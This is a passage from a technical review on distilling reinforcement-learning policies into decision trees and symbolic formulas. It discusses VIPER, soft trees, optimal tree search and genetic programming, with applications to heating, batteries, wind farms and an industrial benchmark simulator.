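Without weights, the temperature test leaves one mixed group, with four "heat" records and one "off". That group has a Gini index of 0.32 and holds half the records, so the average impurity is 0.16. The price test leaves nine records in a nearly even mix, for an average impurity of 0.44. CART therefore chooses the temperature test, and the tree heats whenever the room is cool. It matches the teacher in nine of the ten steps, but in the tenth it heats at the peak price.

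Resampling draws each type of record in proportion to its weight times its number of visits. These products are 1, 4 and 5, so a typical new dataset of ten records contains one warm room, four cool rooms with cheap power and five cool rooms with expensive power. The averages swap to 0.44 for the temperature test and 0.16 for the price test, so CART chooses the price test, and the tree heats whenever power is cheap. This tree agrees with the teacher in only five of the original ten steps, but the total loss from its mistakes is 5 × 0.2 = 1, compared with 5 for the first tree. Bastani and colleagues construct a more extreme case, in which the student that agrees with the teacher more often is a much worse policy.

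If the second tree ran on its own, it would overheat the house. The Q-values don't reflect this because they are calculated as if the teacher takes over after each mistake. The next round should reveal the problem, since the student will heat rooms to 23 °C, where the teacher would switch the heat pump off and further heating carries a larger penalty. A tree with two tests could copy the teacher in all three states.

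### What the bound promises and what CART loses

For Q-DAgger, Bastani and colleagues prove that one of the students produced over $N$ rounds satisfies

$$J(\hat\pi)-J(\pi^*)\le T\varepsilon_N+\tilde O(1)$$

With probability at least $1-\delta$, the best student performs worse than its teacher by at most $T\varepsilon_N$ plus a term that hardly grows with the length of the run, provided $N$ is on the order of $\ell_{\max}^2T^2\log(1/\delta)$. Here $\ell_{\max}$ is an upper limit on the weighted error in any state, and $\varepsilon_N$ is the lowest average weighted error that any single policy of the student's type achieves on the states from all the rounds. The bound doesn't include DAgger's factor $u$ because the weights already account for how much each mistake matters. A student that is right wherever mistakes have serious consequences can have a small $\varepsilon_N$ even if it often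 disagrees with its teacher elsewhere.

DAgger's proof doesn't cover decision trees. It assumes a student whose error is a convex function of its parameters, shaped roughly like a bowl with a single lowest point. For such students, refitting to all the data after every round eventually does about as well, on average, as the best fixed policy chosen in hindsight. A tree's error jumps as its thresholds move, and Bastani and colleagues say no algorithm gives trees the guarantee the proof requires. VIPER's use of CART is therefore a heuristic, with no bound on how much worse the tree can be. Even for students the proof covers, a severe size limit can make $\varepsilon_N$ so large that the resulting bound is of little use.

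For any student, including a tree, the difference between the teacher's expected return and the student's is exactly the expected sum of $V(s)-Q(s,\hat\pi(s))$ over the states the student visits. This identity explains why the weights make sense, but calculating the sum requires running the student, and its return can then be measured directly.

### How well the copies perform

Weighting can make trees much smaller. On the video game Pong, VIPER's smallest tree with a perfect score had 769 nodes, counting leaves, while DAgger's had 7,967. For a score of 20 out of 21, VIPER needed 127 nodes and DAgger needed 3,459. Harder tasks still needed large trees. Bastani and colleagues' tree for HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, had 9,757 nodes and scored 4,014, compared with 4,189 for the network.

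Recent results are mixed. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* copied ten networks into trees with at most 1,024 leaves. Most of the trees performed about as well as their teachers, but on HalfCheetah the tree scored 5,023 against the network's 8,898, and on a walking robot it scored 1,815 against 3,917. On a lunar-landing task, the tree beat its teacher by 233 to 149. *DiPRL* (2026) reports the opposite for the same task, where VIPER's tree scored 164 and its teacher scored 283. This teacher was much better than the first, so a tree copied from it had more performance to lose.

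The pruning study then shrank the trees by running each one, counting how often each node was used, removing the least-used nodes, and restoring them if the return dropped too far. In a version of the lunar-landing task with continuous thrust, the original tree with 1,024 leaves scored 237, a tree with 116 leaves scored 138, and one with 32 leaves scored 206. Scores varied so much between runs that the dip at 116 leaves may be partly chance. Still, the 32-leaf tree kept 78% of the teacher's return, and an engineer could read it in a few minutes.

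VIPER weights each mistake by how much worse the worst action is than the teacher's. This is exact when there are only two actions, but with nine heating setpoints, picking 20 °C instead of the teacher's 21 °C gets the same weight as picking 15 °C. In *Neural-to-Tree Policy Distillation with Policy Improvement Criterion*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2021) built the loss from each action into the rule for splitting the tree. This alone worked only for large trees, so they added a penalty for every disagreement with the teacher.

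Some teachers, such as those trained with the popular RL algorithm PPO, have no Q-values. For these, Bastani and colleagues use the logarithm of the probability that the teacher gives each action, and *From Black Box to Executable Logic* (2026) uses the gap between the scores of the teacher's top two actions. Both substitutes measure how strongly the teacher favors an action. That may differ from how much harm a mistake would do, since a network can consistently favor one action even when the choice doesn't matter.

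### Soft trees

Another approach makes the tree itself trainable in small steps. In a soft tree, a state doesn't go left or right at a node. It goes both ways, with probabilities

$$p_i(x)=\sigma\big(\beta(w_i\cdot x+b_i)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

for one branch and $1-p_i(x)$ for the other. The vector $x$ holds the measurements, the weights $w_i$ and the constant $b_i$ define the test at node $i$, and $\beta$ sets its sharpness. Take a node that tests whether the room is below 21 °C, with the room at 20.9 °C. With $\beta=1$, the "yes" branch gets 52% of the probability, and with $\beta=50$ it gets 99%.

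Each leaf holds a probability for every action. Multiplying the branch probabilities along the path to a leaf gives that leaf's share, and the tree's policy $\pi_{\text{soft}}$ is the average of the leaves weighted by these shares. Every part of this calculation changes smoothly, so the same methods that train neural networks can train the tree to match its teacher. A common measure of the mismatch is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

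$$\sum_a \pi^*(a\mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi^*(a\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{soft}}(a\mid x)}$$

It is zero when the two policies give every action the same probability. Unlike CART's labels, it distinguishes a teacher that assigns heating a probability of 51% from one that assigns it 99%.

A soft tree is hard to read because every node uses all the measurements and every leaf contributes to every action. *Natural Language Specification of Reinforcement Learning Policies through Differentiable Decision Trees* (2021) describes the usual way to convert one into an ordinary tree. The conversion turns each node's soft test into a yes-or-no test on the measurement with the largest weight, rescales the threshold to match, and keeps only the most probable action at each leaf.

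Dropping measurements can change the policy. Suppose a node leads to heating when 0.6 × (21 − indoor temperature) + 0.4 × (5 − outdoor temperature) is greater than zero, with temperatures in °C. At 21.5 °C indoors and −10 °C outdoors, the sum is 5.7, so the heat pump starts before the room falls below 21 °C because it is cold outside. After conversion, the node tests only whether the room is below 21 °C, so the heat pump stays off.

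Researchers disagree about how much performance soft trees lose when they are converted. The 2021 paper says that earlier work had shown conversion to be possible without loss. That work, *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), trained soft trees by RL, with no teacher. But *Optimal Decision Tree Policies* tried the method on its own test problems, and the trees did no better than random actions. DiPRL's experiments include a related kind of policy, a program treated during training as a smooth blend of alternatives. On a task that involves finding a key and opening a door, the policy's score fell from 0.63 to 0.32 when it was converted to a definite program. DiPRL avoids a sudden conversion by making the policy gradually more definite during training.

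Another way to limit the damage is to sharpen the tests but keep all the measurements in them. *Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Element-level Bridge Life-cycle Optimization* (2026) does this for bridge maintenance and calls it freezing the tree. The frozen tree has the same depth and number of nodes as the soft one, but each test still uses a weighted sum of measurements, which is harder to follow than a threshold on one measurement.

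Soft trees may not be worth the extra effort on easy tasks. *Designing Interpretable Approximations to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) distilled the same cart-pole network into soft and ordinary trees, and both kinds matched the network.

### Finding the tree without copying

*Optimal Decision Tree Policies* uses a robot on a 12-by-12 grid of ice full of holes to show why copying a complex policy can make a small tree perform worse. The complex policy often crosses the right-hand side of the grid. VIPER's tree, limited to depth three, used some of its eight leaves to copy the policy's actions there, although the tree itself never got that far, and it steered into holes on the left. It scored 0.19, while a tree of the same depth optimized directly for return scored 0.68.

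The direct method, OMDT, formulates the problem as a mixed-integer linear program, a set of linear equations and inequalities in which some unknowns must be whole numbers. Some unknowns represent how often the policy takes each action in each state, and the equations keep these frequencies consistent with how the system moves between states. Yes-or-no unknowns determine the test at each node and the action at each leaf. A standard solver then searches for the tree with the highest return and, given enough time, proves that no tree of that size does better.

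Given two hours per problem, OMDT equaled or beat VIPER on 11 of 13 problems and proved its tree optimal on seven. On tic-tac-toe, which has 2,424 states, VIPER scored 0.80 and OMDT 0.43. *SPOT* (Xiong, Chumpitaz-Flores and colleagues, 2025) speeds up the search by alternating between two smaller tasks, calculating the value of each state under the current tree and finding the best tree for those values. Given an hour for each of nine problems, the largest with 7,958 states, SPOT beat OMDT on five and did worse on four. On one of those four, SPOT reached 0.64 when it started from a quick OMDT solution, while OMDT alone reached 0.05.

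Like the tree search by Andriushchenko and colleagues, both methods need a complete model of the system, which nobody has for a real heating network. VIPER needs only a simulator and a teacher. For most plants, then, the practical alternative to copying is to train a tree directly by RL, as *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (2024) and *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) propose. An earlier method, Iterative Bounding MDPs, changes the task so that the controller starts each step without access to the measurements. Before acting, it can run any number of tests, each checking whether one measurement is above some threshold. A neural network can learn this modified task, and its tests and final actions form a decision tree.

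### Several controllers at once

Traffic signals at neighboring junctions affect one another, so trees that each copy their own teacher well may still work badly together. In *MAVIPER*, Milani, Zhang and colleagues (2022) tested two ways of extending VIPER to multiple interacting controllers. The simpler one, IVIPER, fits one tree at a time while neural networks run all the other controllers. Each tree therefore learns to work with neural networks that will later be replaced by trees.

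MAVIPER grows the trees together, one level at a time. Before each new split, it predicts what the other trees would do in each recorded state once they are finished, and drops the states in which too few of them would choose correctly. It also gives more weight to states where one controller's mistake would do more harm, averaged over the other controllers' possible actions.

The researchers tested both methods, IVIPER and MAVIPER, on small simulated games. In one, two defenders must cover two targets so that an attacker can't tell which is real. IVIPER's defenders both concentrated on the real target, while MAVIPER's covered one target each. Against a range of attackers, MAVIPER's defenders succeeded about 77% of the time, compared with 33% for IVIPER's. These trees had at most four levels. In a predator-prey game, the differences between the two methods were smaller and often not statistically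 significant.

Teams of controllers in more complicated settings may need much larger trees. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) fitted a separate CART tree to each controller, using 50 inputs and 100,000 recorded decisions. Each tree had about 1,800 leaves at depth 15 and about 4,200 at depth 20. If the signals at ten junctions each needed a tree with 1,800 leaves, an engineer would have to check about 18,000 leaves.

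## Decision-tree controllers for heating, cooling and building energy

Building engineers were turning complicated controllers into short rules before deep RL reached their field. In this early work, the rules imitated model predictive control (MPC), which saved energy in simulation but was hard to maintain. Domahidi, Ullmann and colleagues (2012) point out in *Learning Near-optimal Decision Rules for Energy Efficient Building Control* that most buildings have no engineer on site to supervise MPC, but their existing control hardware can run if-then rules.

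### Rules extracted from MPC

May-Ostendorp, Henze and colleagues (2011), in *Model-predictive control of mixed-mode buildings with rule extraction*, simulated a three-story office in Boulder, Colorado, with air conditioning and windows that a control system could open. An optimizer, given the exact weather for each day, determined whether the windows should be open during each two-hour block of an 11-week summer. The resulting strategy was to cool the structure at night so that it would absorb heat the next day, as many such buildings already do. The calculation took about 12 hours.

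The researchers then fitted a logistic regression to the optimizer's decisions. It converts a weighted sum of measurements into a probability that the windows should be open. This rule kept more than 90% of the optimizer's energy savings relative to a building where the occupants controlled the windows, but only about 70% relative to a sealed, air-conditioned building. The sealed building is the better comparison, because the simulated occupants opened windows on hot afternoons, so almost any rule that kept the windows shut during the day would have saved energy. The rule did worst around weekends, probably because it had no information about when people were in the building. It was also hard to interpret because it had 24 inputs, and the temperatures of two zones on the same floor had weights of 6.57 and −6.52, which nearly cancel when the zones are equally warm.

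*Experimental investigation of model predictive control-based rules for a radiantly cooled office* (May-Ostendorp, Henze and colleagues, 2013) reports a physical test of decision trees fitted with CART to imitate model predictive control (MPC). In simulation, the trees gave nearly all of MPC's energy and comfort benefits. In a test cell with fan-assisted ventilation and cooling built into its structure, they cut cooling energy by 40% on average, with comfort similar to the base case. The researchers estimated that the savings could have been almost twice as large if the weather forecasts, the building model and the assumed heat from people and equipment had matched reality. The mismatch between simulation and the real room therefore reduced performance much more than replacing MPC with trees did.

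Domahidi and colleagues used rules even simpler than a tree. Each rule is a single test, such as whether the room is above 24 °C, and it votes for or against switching something on. The AdaBoost algorithm fits one test, gives more weight to the records that this test got wrong, fits the next test, and so on. The final decision $d$ is a weighted vote:

$$d=\operatorname{sign}\Big(\sum_j a_j h_j\Big),\qquad a_j=\tfrac12\ln\frac{1-\varepsilon_j}{\varepsilon_j}$$

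Here $h_j$ is the vote of test $j$, either $+1$ or $-1$, and $\varepsilon_j$ is the weighted share of records the test gets wrong. A test with $\varepsilon_j = 0.10$ has a weight of 1.10, and one with $\varepsilon_j = 0.40$ has a weight of 0.20.

The researchers simulated six buildings under MPC for a year. They fitted 200 tests to its decisions, drawing on 126 possible inputs, and kept the 50 most important tests. In simulation, the resulting controllers came close to MPC on energy and comfort and clearly beat rules that engineers had designed by hand. A single set of 50 tests fitted to all six buildings worked about as well as a separate set for each. However, the tests settled only two on/off choices, one for the energy-recovery system and one for free cooling. MPC still made every other decision, including the position of the blinds, so the experiment does not show how well a building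 would run on rules alone. Although each test is easy to read, a technician would have to add up the votes from all 50 to predict a decision.

Later field tests tried extracted rules in working offices. Bursill, O'Brien and Beausoleil-Morrison (2019), in *Experimental application of classification learning to generate simplified model predictive controls*, ran a five-week experiment in a shared office toward the end of the heating season. Model predictive control (MPC) used 23% less heating energy than conventional control in similar weather, and a simplified version with fewer than 50 lines of rules kept 95% of that saving.

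The team then ran a field study in 27 offices at Carleton University in Canada, described in *Multi-zone field study of rule extraction control to simplify implementation* (2020). Bursill reports the savings from four weeks of testing per method and season in the thesis *An Approach to Data-Driven Sensing and Predictive Supervisory Control for Commercial Buildings*. MPC cut energy use by 42% in the cooling season and 18% in the heating season, while the extracted rules cut it by 27% and 33%. Differences between the test weeks probably explain part of these gaps, since a simplified copy has no obvious reason to save almost twice as much heating energy as the original. The plain average over the two seasons is 30% for both methods, which fits Bursill's conclusion that their savings are comparable.

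### A tree copied from a neural planner

An and colleagues applied the same idea to a planner that used a neural network as its model of the building. This was the conventional controller whose setpoints had varied so much when they replayed one day ten times. Their method has four steps:

1. Train a neural network on the building's records to predict the room temperature 15 minutes ahead from the current temperature, the weather, the number of people and the setpoints.
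2. For a given state, draw 1,000 random sequences of setpoints covering the next 20 steps, or five hours. Predict the result of each sequence with the network, score it for energy and comfort, and take the first setpoint of the best one. This search is called random shooting.
3. Repeat the search for the same state and record the setpoint that wins most often.
4. Do this for many states, then fit a CART tree to the results with no limit on its depth.

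The choice of states matters because each search takes about half a second. A grid with 20 values for each of five inputs would need 3.2 million searches, or about 444 hours. An and colleagues instead took states from the building's records and added small random changes, so that the tree would also learn what to do in slightly different weather.

### Checking and editing the leaves

A tree divides all possible inputs into boxes, one for each leaf. If a leaf applies only when the room is below 19 °C and the outside air is above 5 °C, its box contains every state that meets both conditions, whatever the wind or humidity. A short program can list all the boxes and check the setpoint in each.

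An and colleagues used a winter comfort range of 20 to 23.5 °C and set two firm requirements. The setpoint must be above the room temperature when the room is too cold, and below it when the room is too warm. If a leaf's setpoint breaks either requirement, the program replaces it with the middle of the comfort range.

The tree for Pittsburgh had 599 leaves, and all passed the check. The tree for Tucson had 1,646 leaves, and 88 failed. All 88 applied to cold rooms and chose a setpoint no higher than the current temperature, which would have left the room cold. The check found these faults before the tree controlled anything. Each repair changed one number without affecting any other leaf, whereas changing a weight in a neural network would alter its actions in many states.

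The guarantee covers the setpoint, not the room temperature, so a heater that is too small could still leave the room cold. As printed, the algorithm also checks only leaves whose whole box lies outside the comfort range. It would miss a leaf for rooms between 19.5 and 20.5 °C unless someone first split that leaf at 20 °C.

When the room is already within the comfort range, the right setpoint depends on what the weather does next, so there is no simple requirement to check. An and colleagues therefore estimated the probability that the room would stay comfortable. They drew states from the slightly altered records, applied the tree, and used the neural network to predict the temperature one step later. The predicted temperature stayed in the comfort range in 94.6% of cases in Pittsburgh and 95.1% in Tucson.

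They argue that checking one step is equivalent to checking many, since a room that eventually becomes uncomfortable must cross the limit at some step. A one-step check can find the states where this happens, but the 94.6% chance of staying comfortable covers only 15 minutes. If every step carried an independent 5.4% risk, a room would stay comfortable for five hours only about a third of the time. Real violations tend to cluster on difficult days, so the true chance is probably higher. The 94.6% estimate also relies on the same neural network that produced the tree's training labels, so an error in that network could affect both the tree and the check.

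### What "68.4% more energy" means

An and colleagues tested the trees in EnergyPlus, the US Department of Energy's building simulator, on a five-zone building with 463 m² of floor space. Each test simulated one January. They report that their method "saves 68.4% more energy" than CLUE, the best earlier planner, which also accounts for uncertainty in its predictions. This means that the method's savings were 68.4% larger than CLUE's, not that it used 68.4% less energy. The savings below are relative to the building's default rules, and are matched to cities on the assumption that the paper lists them in its usual order.

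| City | CLUE's saving (kWh per month) | Tree's saving (kWh per month) | Extra saving (kWh per month) | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pittsburgh | 129.6 | 149.6 | 20.0 | 15% |
| Tucson | 32.5 | 71.8 | 39.3 | 121% |
| Both together | 162.1 | 221.4 | 59.3 | 37% |

The headline figure is, apart from rounding, the average of the 15% increase in Pittsburgh and the 121% increase in Tucson. The Tucson increase is large mostly because CLUE saved only 32.5 kWh there. Adding the two cities' savings before taking the percentage gives 37%. At 30 cents per kWh, the tree would save about 6 dollars a month more than CLUE in Pittsburgh and 12 dollars more in Tucson, for a building several times the size of a house.

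The tree saved more than the kind of planner it imitates because that planner searches at random. A thousand random sequences cover very few of the possible 20-step plans, so the best one found may start with a poor setpoint and score well only because of good ones later. The planner then carries out the poor first setpoint. Suppose 20 °C is the best setpoint and comes first in the winning plan in 40% of searches, more often than any other. The planner picks a worse setpoint 60% of the time, but a tree trained on the most frequent choice always picks 20 °C.

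Labelling each state with the setpoint that wins the most searches doesn't always help. If 20 and 21 °C are both good and each wins 30% of the searches, while 15 °C is bad and wins 40%, the tree learns the bad setpoint. Where the method does help, the benefit comes from repeating the search and not from the tree. The planner could probably get much of the same improvement by repeating its own search, since labelling one state took 16.8 seconds on average and the planner has 15 minutes between decisions. The tree takes 0.19 milliseconds per decision, compared with 326 for CLUE, but this speed is useful mainly on very cheap hardware.

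The trees were also much larger than they needed to be. Control performance, measured as comfort divided by energy use, levelled off within 100 labelled states in both cities, after about 28 minutes of computing. A tree fitted to 100 states can have at most 100 leaves. With more states the trees kept growing, because CART without a size limit splits until each leaf contains only one action. Most of the 1,646 leaves in the Tucson tree therefore seem to have made it harder to read without improving control.

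### Soft trees for homes

Soft trees, in which a state goes partly down both branches at each test, have also been used in home energy control. Gokhale, Karimi Madahi and colleagues (2024) introduced them there with *Distill2Explain*, which copies the Q-values of a deep RL controller. According to *Value-oriented policy distillation for interpretable wind farm power control* (Bruninx, Verstraeten and colleagues, 2026), the method converts the soft tests into definite rules when the tree is used.

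A soft tree usually has the same fixed depth on every branch, even where the decision is easy. Training can also be unstable, because a small change near the top affects everything below it. Van Puyvelde, Zareh and Develder (2025), in *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Heat Pump Control through Asymmetric Differentiable Decision Trees*, grow the tree one node at a time and leave earlier nodes unchanged. After adding each node, they find the leaf whose action probabilities differ most from the teacher's, measured by KL divergence, and split that leaf next. If the teacher always switches the heat pump off in a warm room, one leaf can cover that case and the remaining nodes can handle cold mornings.

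Van Puyvelde and colleagues tested decision-tree controllers on a simulated Brussels house. The trees used the hour, the room temperature, the outdoor temperature and the lower comfort limit to select one of five power levels. The researchers compared full and asymmetric trees with 3, 7, 15 and 31 nodes. Given enough nodes, the asymmetric trees came closer to the teacher controller's daily reward than full trees of the same size. This is encouraging, since a person can read 31 nodes in one sitting. But the test lasted only 14 days, so it could easily have missed a cold spell or a change of season.

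*Three Pathways to Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Interpretable Model and Policy Networks* (Graf and Emami, 2024) shows why a longer test matters. Graf and Emami trained a soft tree directly by RL, without a teacher, to cool a simulated home where electricity cost ten times as much between noon and 6 p.m. They compared it with a deep RL controller that used 26 inputs and a hand-written rule that used only two, the current and future price. The rule cooled the house to 15 °C before the expensive hours, effectively turned the cooling off during them, and held 20 °C the rest of the time. They tuned or trained all three controllers on June and then ran them unchanged in nine other months.

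The hand-written rule had the lowest overall cost, and deep RL did no better than the tree. The rule did badly in cool months because it kept cooling a house that didn't need it. An engineer would see this fault at once and add a condition on the outdoor temperature. Faults in the soft tree would be harder to see and fix because its weighted tests were hard to interpret. When training started from the hand-written rule, the tree roughly matched the rule's June cost, but training sometimes moved it far from the rule and made it worse.

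### Batteries, wind farms and factories

A battery is harder for a small tree to control than a heat pump, because a good decision depends on prices and demand hours ahead. In *Explainable Data-driven Deep Reinforcement Learning Methods for Optimal Energy Management in Buildings*, Butt, Huang and colleagues (2026) used three months of summer data from a campus office building with solar panels and a battery. Over roughly the last 19 days, their best neural controller scored 568 on a measure of profit that counts the battery's actual operation as 0. A tree of depth five that imitated this controller scored 29, about 5% of the neural controller's gain.

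Some of that loss arises because Butt and colleagues built the tree to only charge, discharge or idle, while the neural controller could choose any current between full discharge and full charge. They also fitted a tree to the battery's recorded operation, and it scored −1,420, although the recorded operation itself counts as 0. They conclude that the trees cannot replace the neural controllers, but that the tree that scored 29 could replace the existing controls if the owner wants something transparent.

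The teacher's score is also uncertain. When the researchers retrained the teacher without the humidity reading, its score dropped from 568 to 32.5, and without the current demand it rose to 591. Humidity may stand in for sunshine, but such a large effect on a battery's profit suggests that chance in training also plays a part. Before installing the distilled tree, an engineer would want to know why it tests humidity.

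Bruninx and colleagues had much better results with small trees on a wind farm. Belgian wind farms pay when they produce more or less than they announced, at a price that depends on whether the grid has too much or too little power. A farm can reduce these costs by cutting its output when the grid has a surplus. In a simulation of the last six months of 2023, based on data from a 370 MW offshore farm, the neural network used to train the trees cut costs by 93% compared with no control. A tree of depth three cut them by 77%, a tree of depth two by 62%, and a simple price threshold, which is common in the industry, by 54%.

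One reason for the difference from the office battery may be that errors hardly compound on the wind farm, which can't store its power and settles its costs every 15 minutes.

The best readable controller on the wind farm was an explainable boosting machine rather than a tree. Bruninx and colleagues used this model, which adds up one curve for each input and one heat map for each chosen pair of inputs. Its full version cut costs by 89%, but it included an effect that no market expert could justify: when the farm had already produced more than it announced, the controller raised output further, even if the excess came from a forecast error and the grid already had too much power. After the researchers replaced this effect and kept only those that experts could defend, the saving fell to 80%. Giving more weight to valuable decisions during training brought it back to 82%. In this case, making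 the policy defensible reduced the saving more than making it readable, since the full readable version had lost only about four percentage points compared with the neural controller.

Factories have similar reasons to want readable controllers. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (2026) lists operator acceptance, along with performance, as a condition for industrial use. In the plant it examines, an RL controller ran on real equipment and set each energy converter to off or to one of two preset temperatures. A decision tree would suit so few actions, but the controller was not distilled into one.

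### Trees on real equipment

The most thorough hardware test of a tree controller used trees that were not trained to imitate another controller. *TreeC* (2023) represents a tree as a list of numbers that specify the measurements it tests, the thresholds and the actions, and searches for the list that performs best in a simulator. On the simulated Brussels house, the search found a simple strategy of keeping the room just above the lower comfort limit while people were at home.

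Ruddick, Ceusters and colleagues (2024), in *Real-world validation of safe reinforcement learning*, ran decision-tree controllers for 48 days on four copies of a house's electrical system. Each copy had real solar panels and a real battery, and electric heaters imitated the household's consumption and its car charger. The researchers had found the trees by searching through a million candidates on three months of data. Because the four batteries and solar installations differed, they moved each controller to another copy every day so that every controller ran equally often on each. An action filter protected the grid connection throughout.

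The trees, MPC and the default rules came within 0.6% of one another on cost, while the RL controller, which was still learning, cost 25.5% more. The default rules just stored surplus solar power and charged the car immediately, so the trees saved no meaningful amount compared with these simple rules. The trees were the safest, exceeding the grid limit by 27 Wh in total, compared with 594 Wh for RL. They did worse than in simulation because their training data, from January to March, did not represent the test conditions well enough. The experiment also required every battery to be full at 15:00 each day, which left less room for planning than a real home would.

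Ruddick later compared the methods across simulated Belgian homes. They reduced costs, especially in homes with poor insulation, solar panels or a car charger, but on average the savings did not yet justify the cost and effort of installation. Using a readable tree does little to change that, because someone still has to fit the sensors and build a simulator.

Field evidence for learned control of buildings is scarce. In *Lessons learned from field demonstrations of model predictive control and reinforcement learning*, Khabbazi, Pergantis and colleagues (2025) counted 16 papers on RL for heating and cooling that included field tests and 638 that did not. For MPC, the counts were 90 and 2,148. Field evidence is even scarcer for trees copied from neural controllers. An and colleagues and Van Puyvelde and colleagues worked entirely in simulation, and Butt and colleagues replayed recorded data.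 The rules in the Carleton offices were tested in real rooms, but they were copied from MPC rather than a neural controller, and each test lasted four weeks.

Occupants could cause problems that these tests would miss. They open windows, bring in electric heaters and override thermostats, and a tree trained on a simulator's regular schedules may have no leaf with a sensible action for a room that is cold because of an open window. A fair test would run for at least a year and alternate between the tree and the existing controls, much as Ruddick and colleagues rotated their controllers. With underfloor heating, the controllers would have to alternate weekly instead of daily, because the floor carries heat from one controller's last day into the next one's first.

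## Searching directly for readable formulas and programs

Ruddick and colleagues found the decision trees they ran on real batteries and solar panels by searching directly in a simulator, rather than by distilling them from a neural network. Researchers use the same approach to find symbolic policies, which are short formulas or programs.

The argument for searching directly for a formula or program, without ever building a neural network, is that the search can score every candidate on what the operator wants, such as low energy use or short journeys, whereas distillation rewards a student model for agreeing with its teacher. Each candidate also has to control the simulated plant alone, so a formula scores poorly if it is too simple to complete a control sequence it has started.

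Like decision trees, formulas can't be improved in small steps the way a neural network can, because a "plus" can't be changed gradually into a "times". A search has to try out formulas from an enormous number of possibilities, and search methods differ mainly in how they choose which formula to try next.

### Genetic programming

Genetic programming, which John Koza introduced in 1992, improves a population of formulas by imitating breeding. It stores each formula as an expression tree, with operations at the branching points and measurements or constants at the ends. The tree for the proportional heat pump rule, $0.3\,(21.2-T)$, has a multiplication at the top. Its two branches lead to the constant 0.3 and a subtraction, and the subtraction's branches lead to 21.2 and the room temperature $T$.

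Hein, Udluft and Runkler (2017), in *Interpretable Policies for Reinforcement Learning by Genetic Programming*, used the following procedure to look for industrial controllers:

1. Generate up to 1,000 random formulas from the available measurements, constants and operations.
2. Let each formula control a simulated plant, and record its return.
3. Choose parents by tournament: draw three formulas at random and take the best.
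4. Cross two parents by cutting a branch from each and swapping the branches.
5. Mutate the constants in some of the best formulas, and keep a changed version if it scores higher.
6. Simplify some formulas, for instance by replacing the sum of two constants with one constant.
7. Add new random formulas, which make up 30% of the next generation, and return to step 2. Stop after 1,000 generations.

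Suppose the parents in step 4 are

$$0.3\,(21.2-T)+0.1\qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.4+0.02\,(5-T_{\text{out}})$$

where $T_{\text{out}}$ is the outdoor temperature. Swapping the 0.1 for the branch $0.02\,(5-T_{\text{out}})$ produces

$$0.3\,(21.2-T)+0.02\,(5-T_{\text{out}})\qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.4+0.1$$

The first child responds to both the room and the weather, while each parent responded to only one of them. The second child responds to neither, so it simplifies to 0.5 and will probably lose its next tournament. A mutation of the first child might change 0.3 to 0.32, since the new value comes from a normal distribution whose standard deviation is a tenth of the old value.

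Longer formulas can describe more policies, so a search without limits tends to produce long ones. One remedy is to rank each formula $\pi$ by

$$F(\pi)-\lambda\,C(\pi)$$

where $F$ is its average return, $C$ its complexity and $\lambda$ the return that each extra unit of complexity has to earn. Someone then has to choose $\lambda$ before seeing any results. Hein and colleagues avoided this choice by capping complexity at 100 and keeping the best formula found at each level. They counted 1 for every measurement, constant, addition, subtraction or multiplication, 2 for a division, and 5 for an "if". The first child above has a complexity of 11. An engineer can read down the finished list and stop where longer formulas bring little improvement, or raise the price of any operation that the plant's staff find confusing.

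### Formulas against a neural network on the Industrial Benchmark

The Industrial Benchmark is a simulated plant from Siemens that reproduces common industrial difficulties without modeling any particular machine. Gu and colleagues later used it for their combination of PI control and RL. The controller can raise or lower three settings, called velocity, gain and shift. A load that it can't influence, comparable to the demand on a power station, also affects the plant. The reward at each step is

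$$r=-c-3f$$

where $c$ is the consumption of power or fuel and $f$ is fatigue, or wear. The two respond in opposite ways to the controller's actions. Effects arrive late and vary randomly, and part of the plant's state is invisible. The controller therefore needs a history: six measurements from each of the last 30 steps, or 180 numbers.

Hein and colleagues assumed that nobody would let an untrained controller experiment on a real plant, so they trained neural networks on recorded operating data to predict consumption and fatigue. They then used these networks as a simulator to develop two kinds of controller, a neural policy and formulas from genetic programming. They also used genetic programming for symbolic regression, which fits a formula to data without fixing its form in advance. The data were 100,000 decisions by the neural policy, so these formulas imitated that policy.

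On the learned model, the neural policy had a penalty of 165.5 (lower is better). The formulas evolved for control usually did somewhat worse, though one of the ten runs found a slightly better one. On the benchmark itself, typical formulas evolved for control beat the neural policy from complexity 11 upward. The neural policy's complexity, by the same count, was 43,617. Formulas evolved to imitate the neural policy performed very badly, although their search had ten times as many formulas in each generation.

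The ten independent runs also arrived at similar controllers. Their rules for changing the shift setting $h$ all combined the outside load $p$ with a value of $h$ from two to four steps earlier, in the form $\alpha p+\beta h_{t-3}$ with constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$. A simpler example comes from mountain car, a standard task in which a weak engine can climb a hill only by rocking the car back and forth. The best formula of complexity 1 was

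$$a=v$$

The controller pushes the car in the direction it is already moving. This gets the car to the top every time, though longer formulas get it there in fewer steps.

### Why imitation was the worse target

Errors in the learned model partly shaped the neural policy. If the model wrongly predicts little wear at some unusual combination of velocity and gain, a policy with thousands of weights can learn to steer the plant there and collect a reward that doesn't exist. A formula with five or six terms is too simple to target that combination so precisely, so it has to rely on broader patterns, which are more likely to be real. Hein and colleagues concluded that the network had overfitted the model in this way, so even a perfect copy of the network would have had the same fault.

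The copies were also far from perfect. Symbolic regression minimizes the average difference between the formula's action and the network's, whether or not the difference matters in that state. It fitted the three actions separately, without accounting for how well the formulas worked together. It also learned only from states that the neural policy had visited, which is a form of behavior cloning, so its errors compounded. On mountain car, which has two measurements and one action, imitation did almost as well as direct search.

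Two features of the experiment limit how far its results apply to other plants. The imitation method did not collect data from the student's own states, as DAgger does, or give more weight to serious mistakes, as VIPER does, so better distillation might have narrowed the gap. The network's disadvantage also came from training on a flawed model. Where engineers have an accurate simulator, as for some heating systems, a network has fewer model errors to exploit, and its extra flexibility is more likely to help.

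### Formulas for traffic signals

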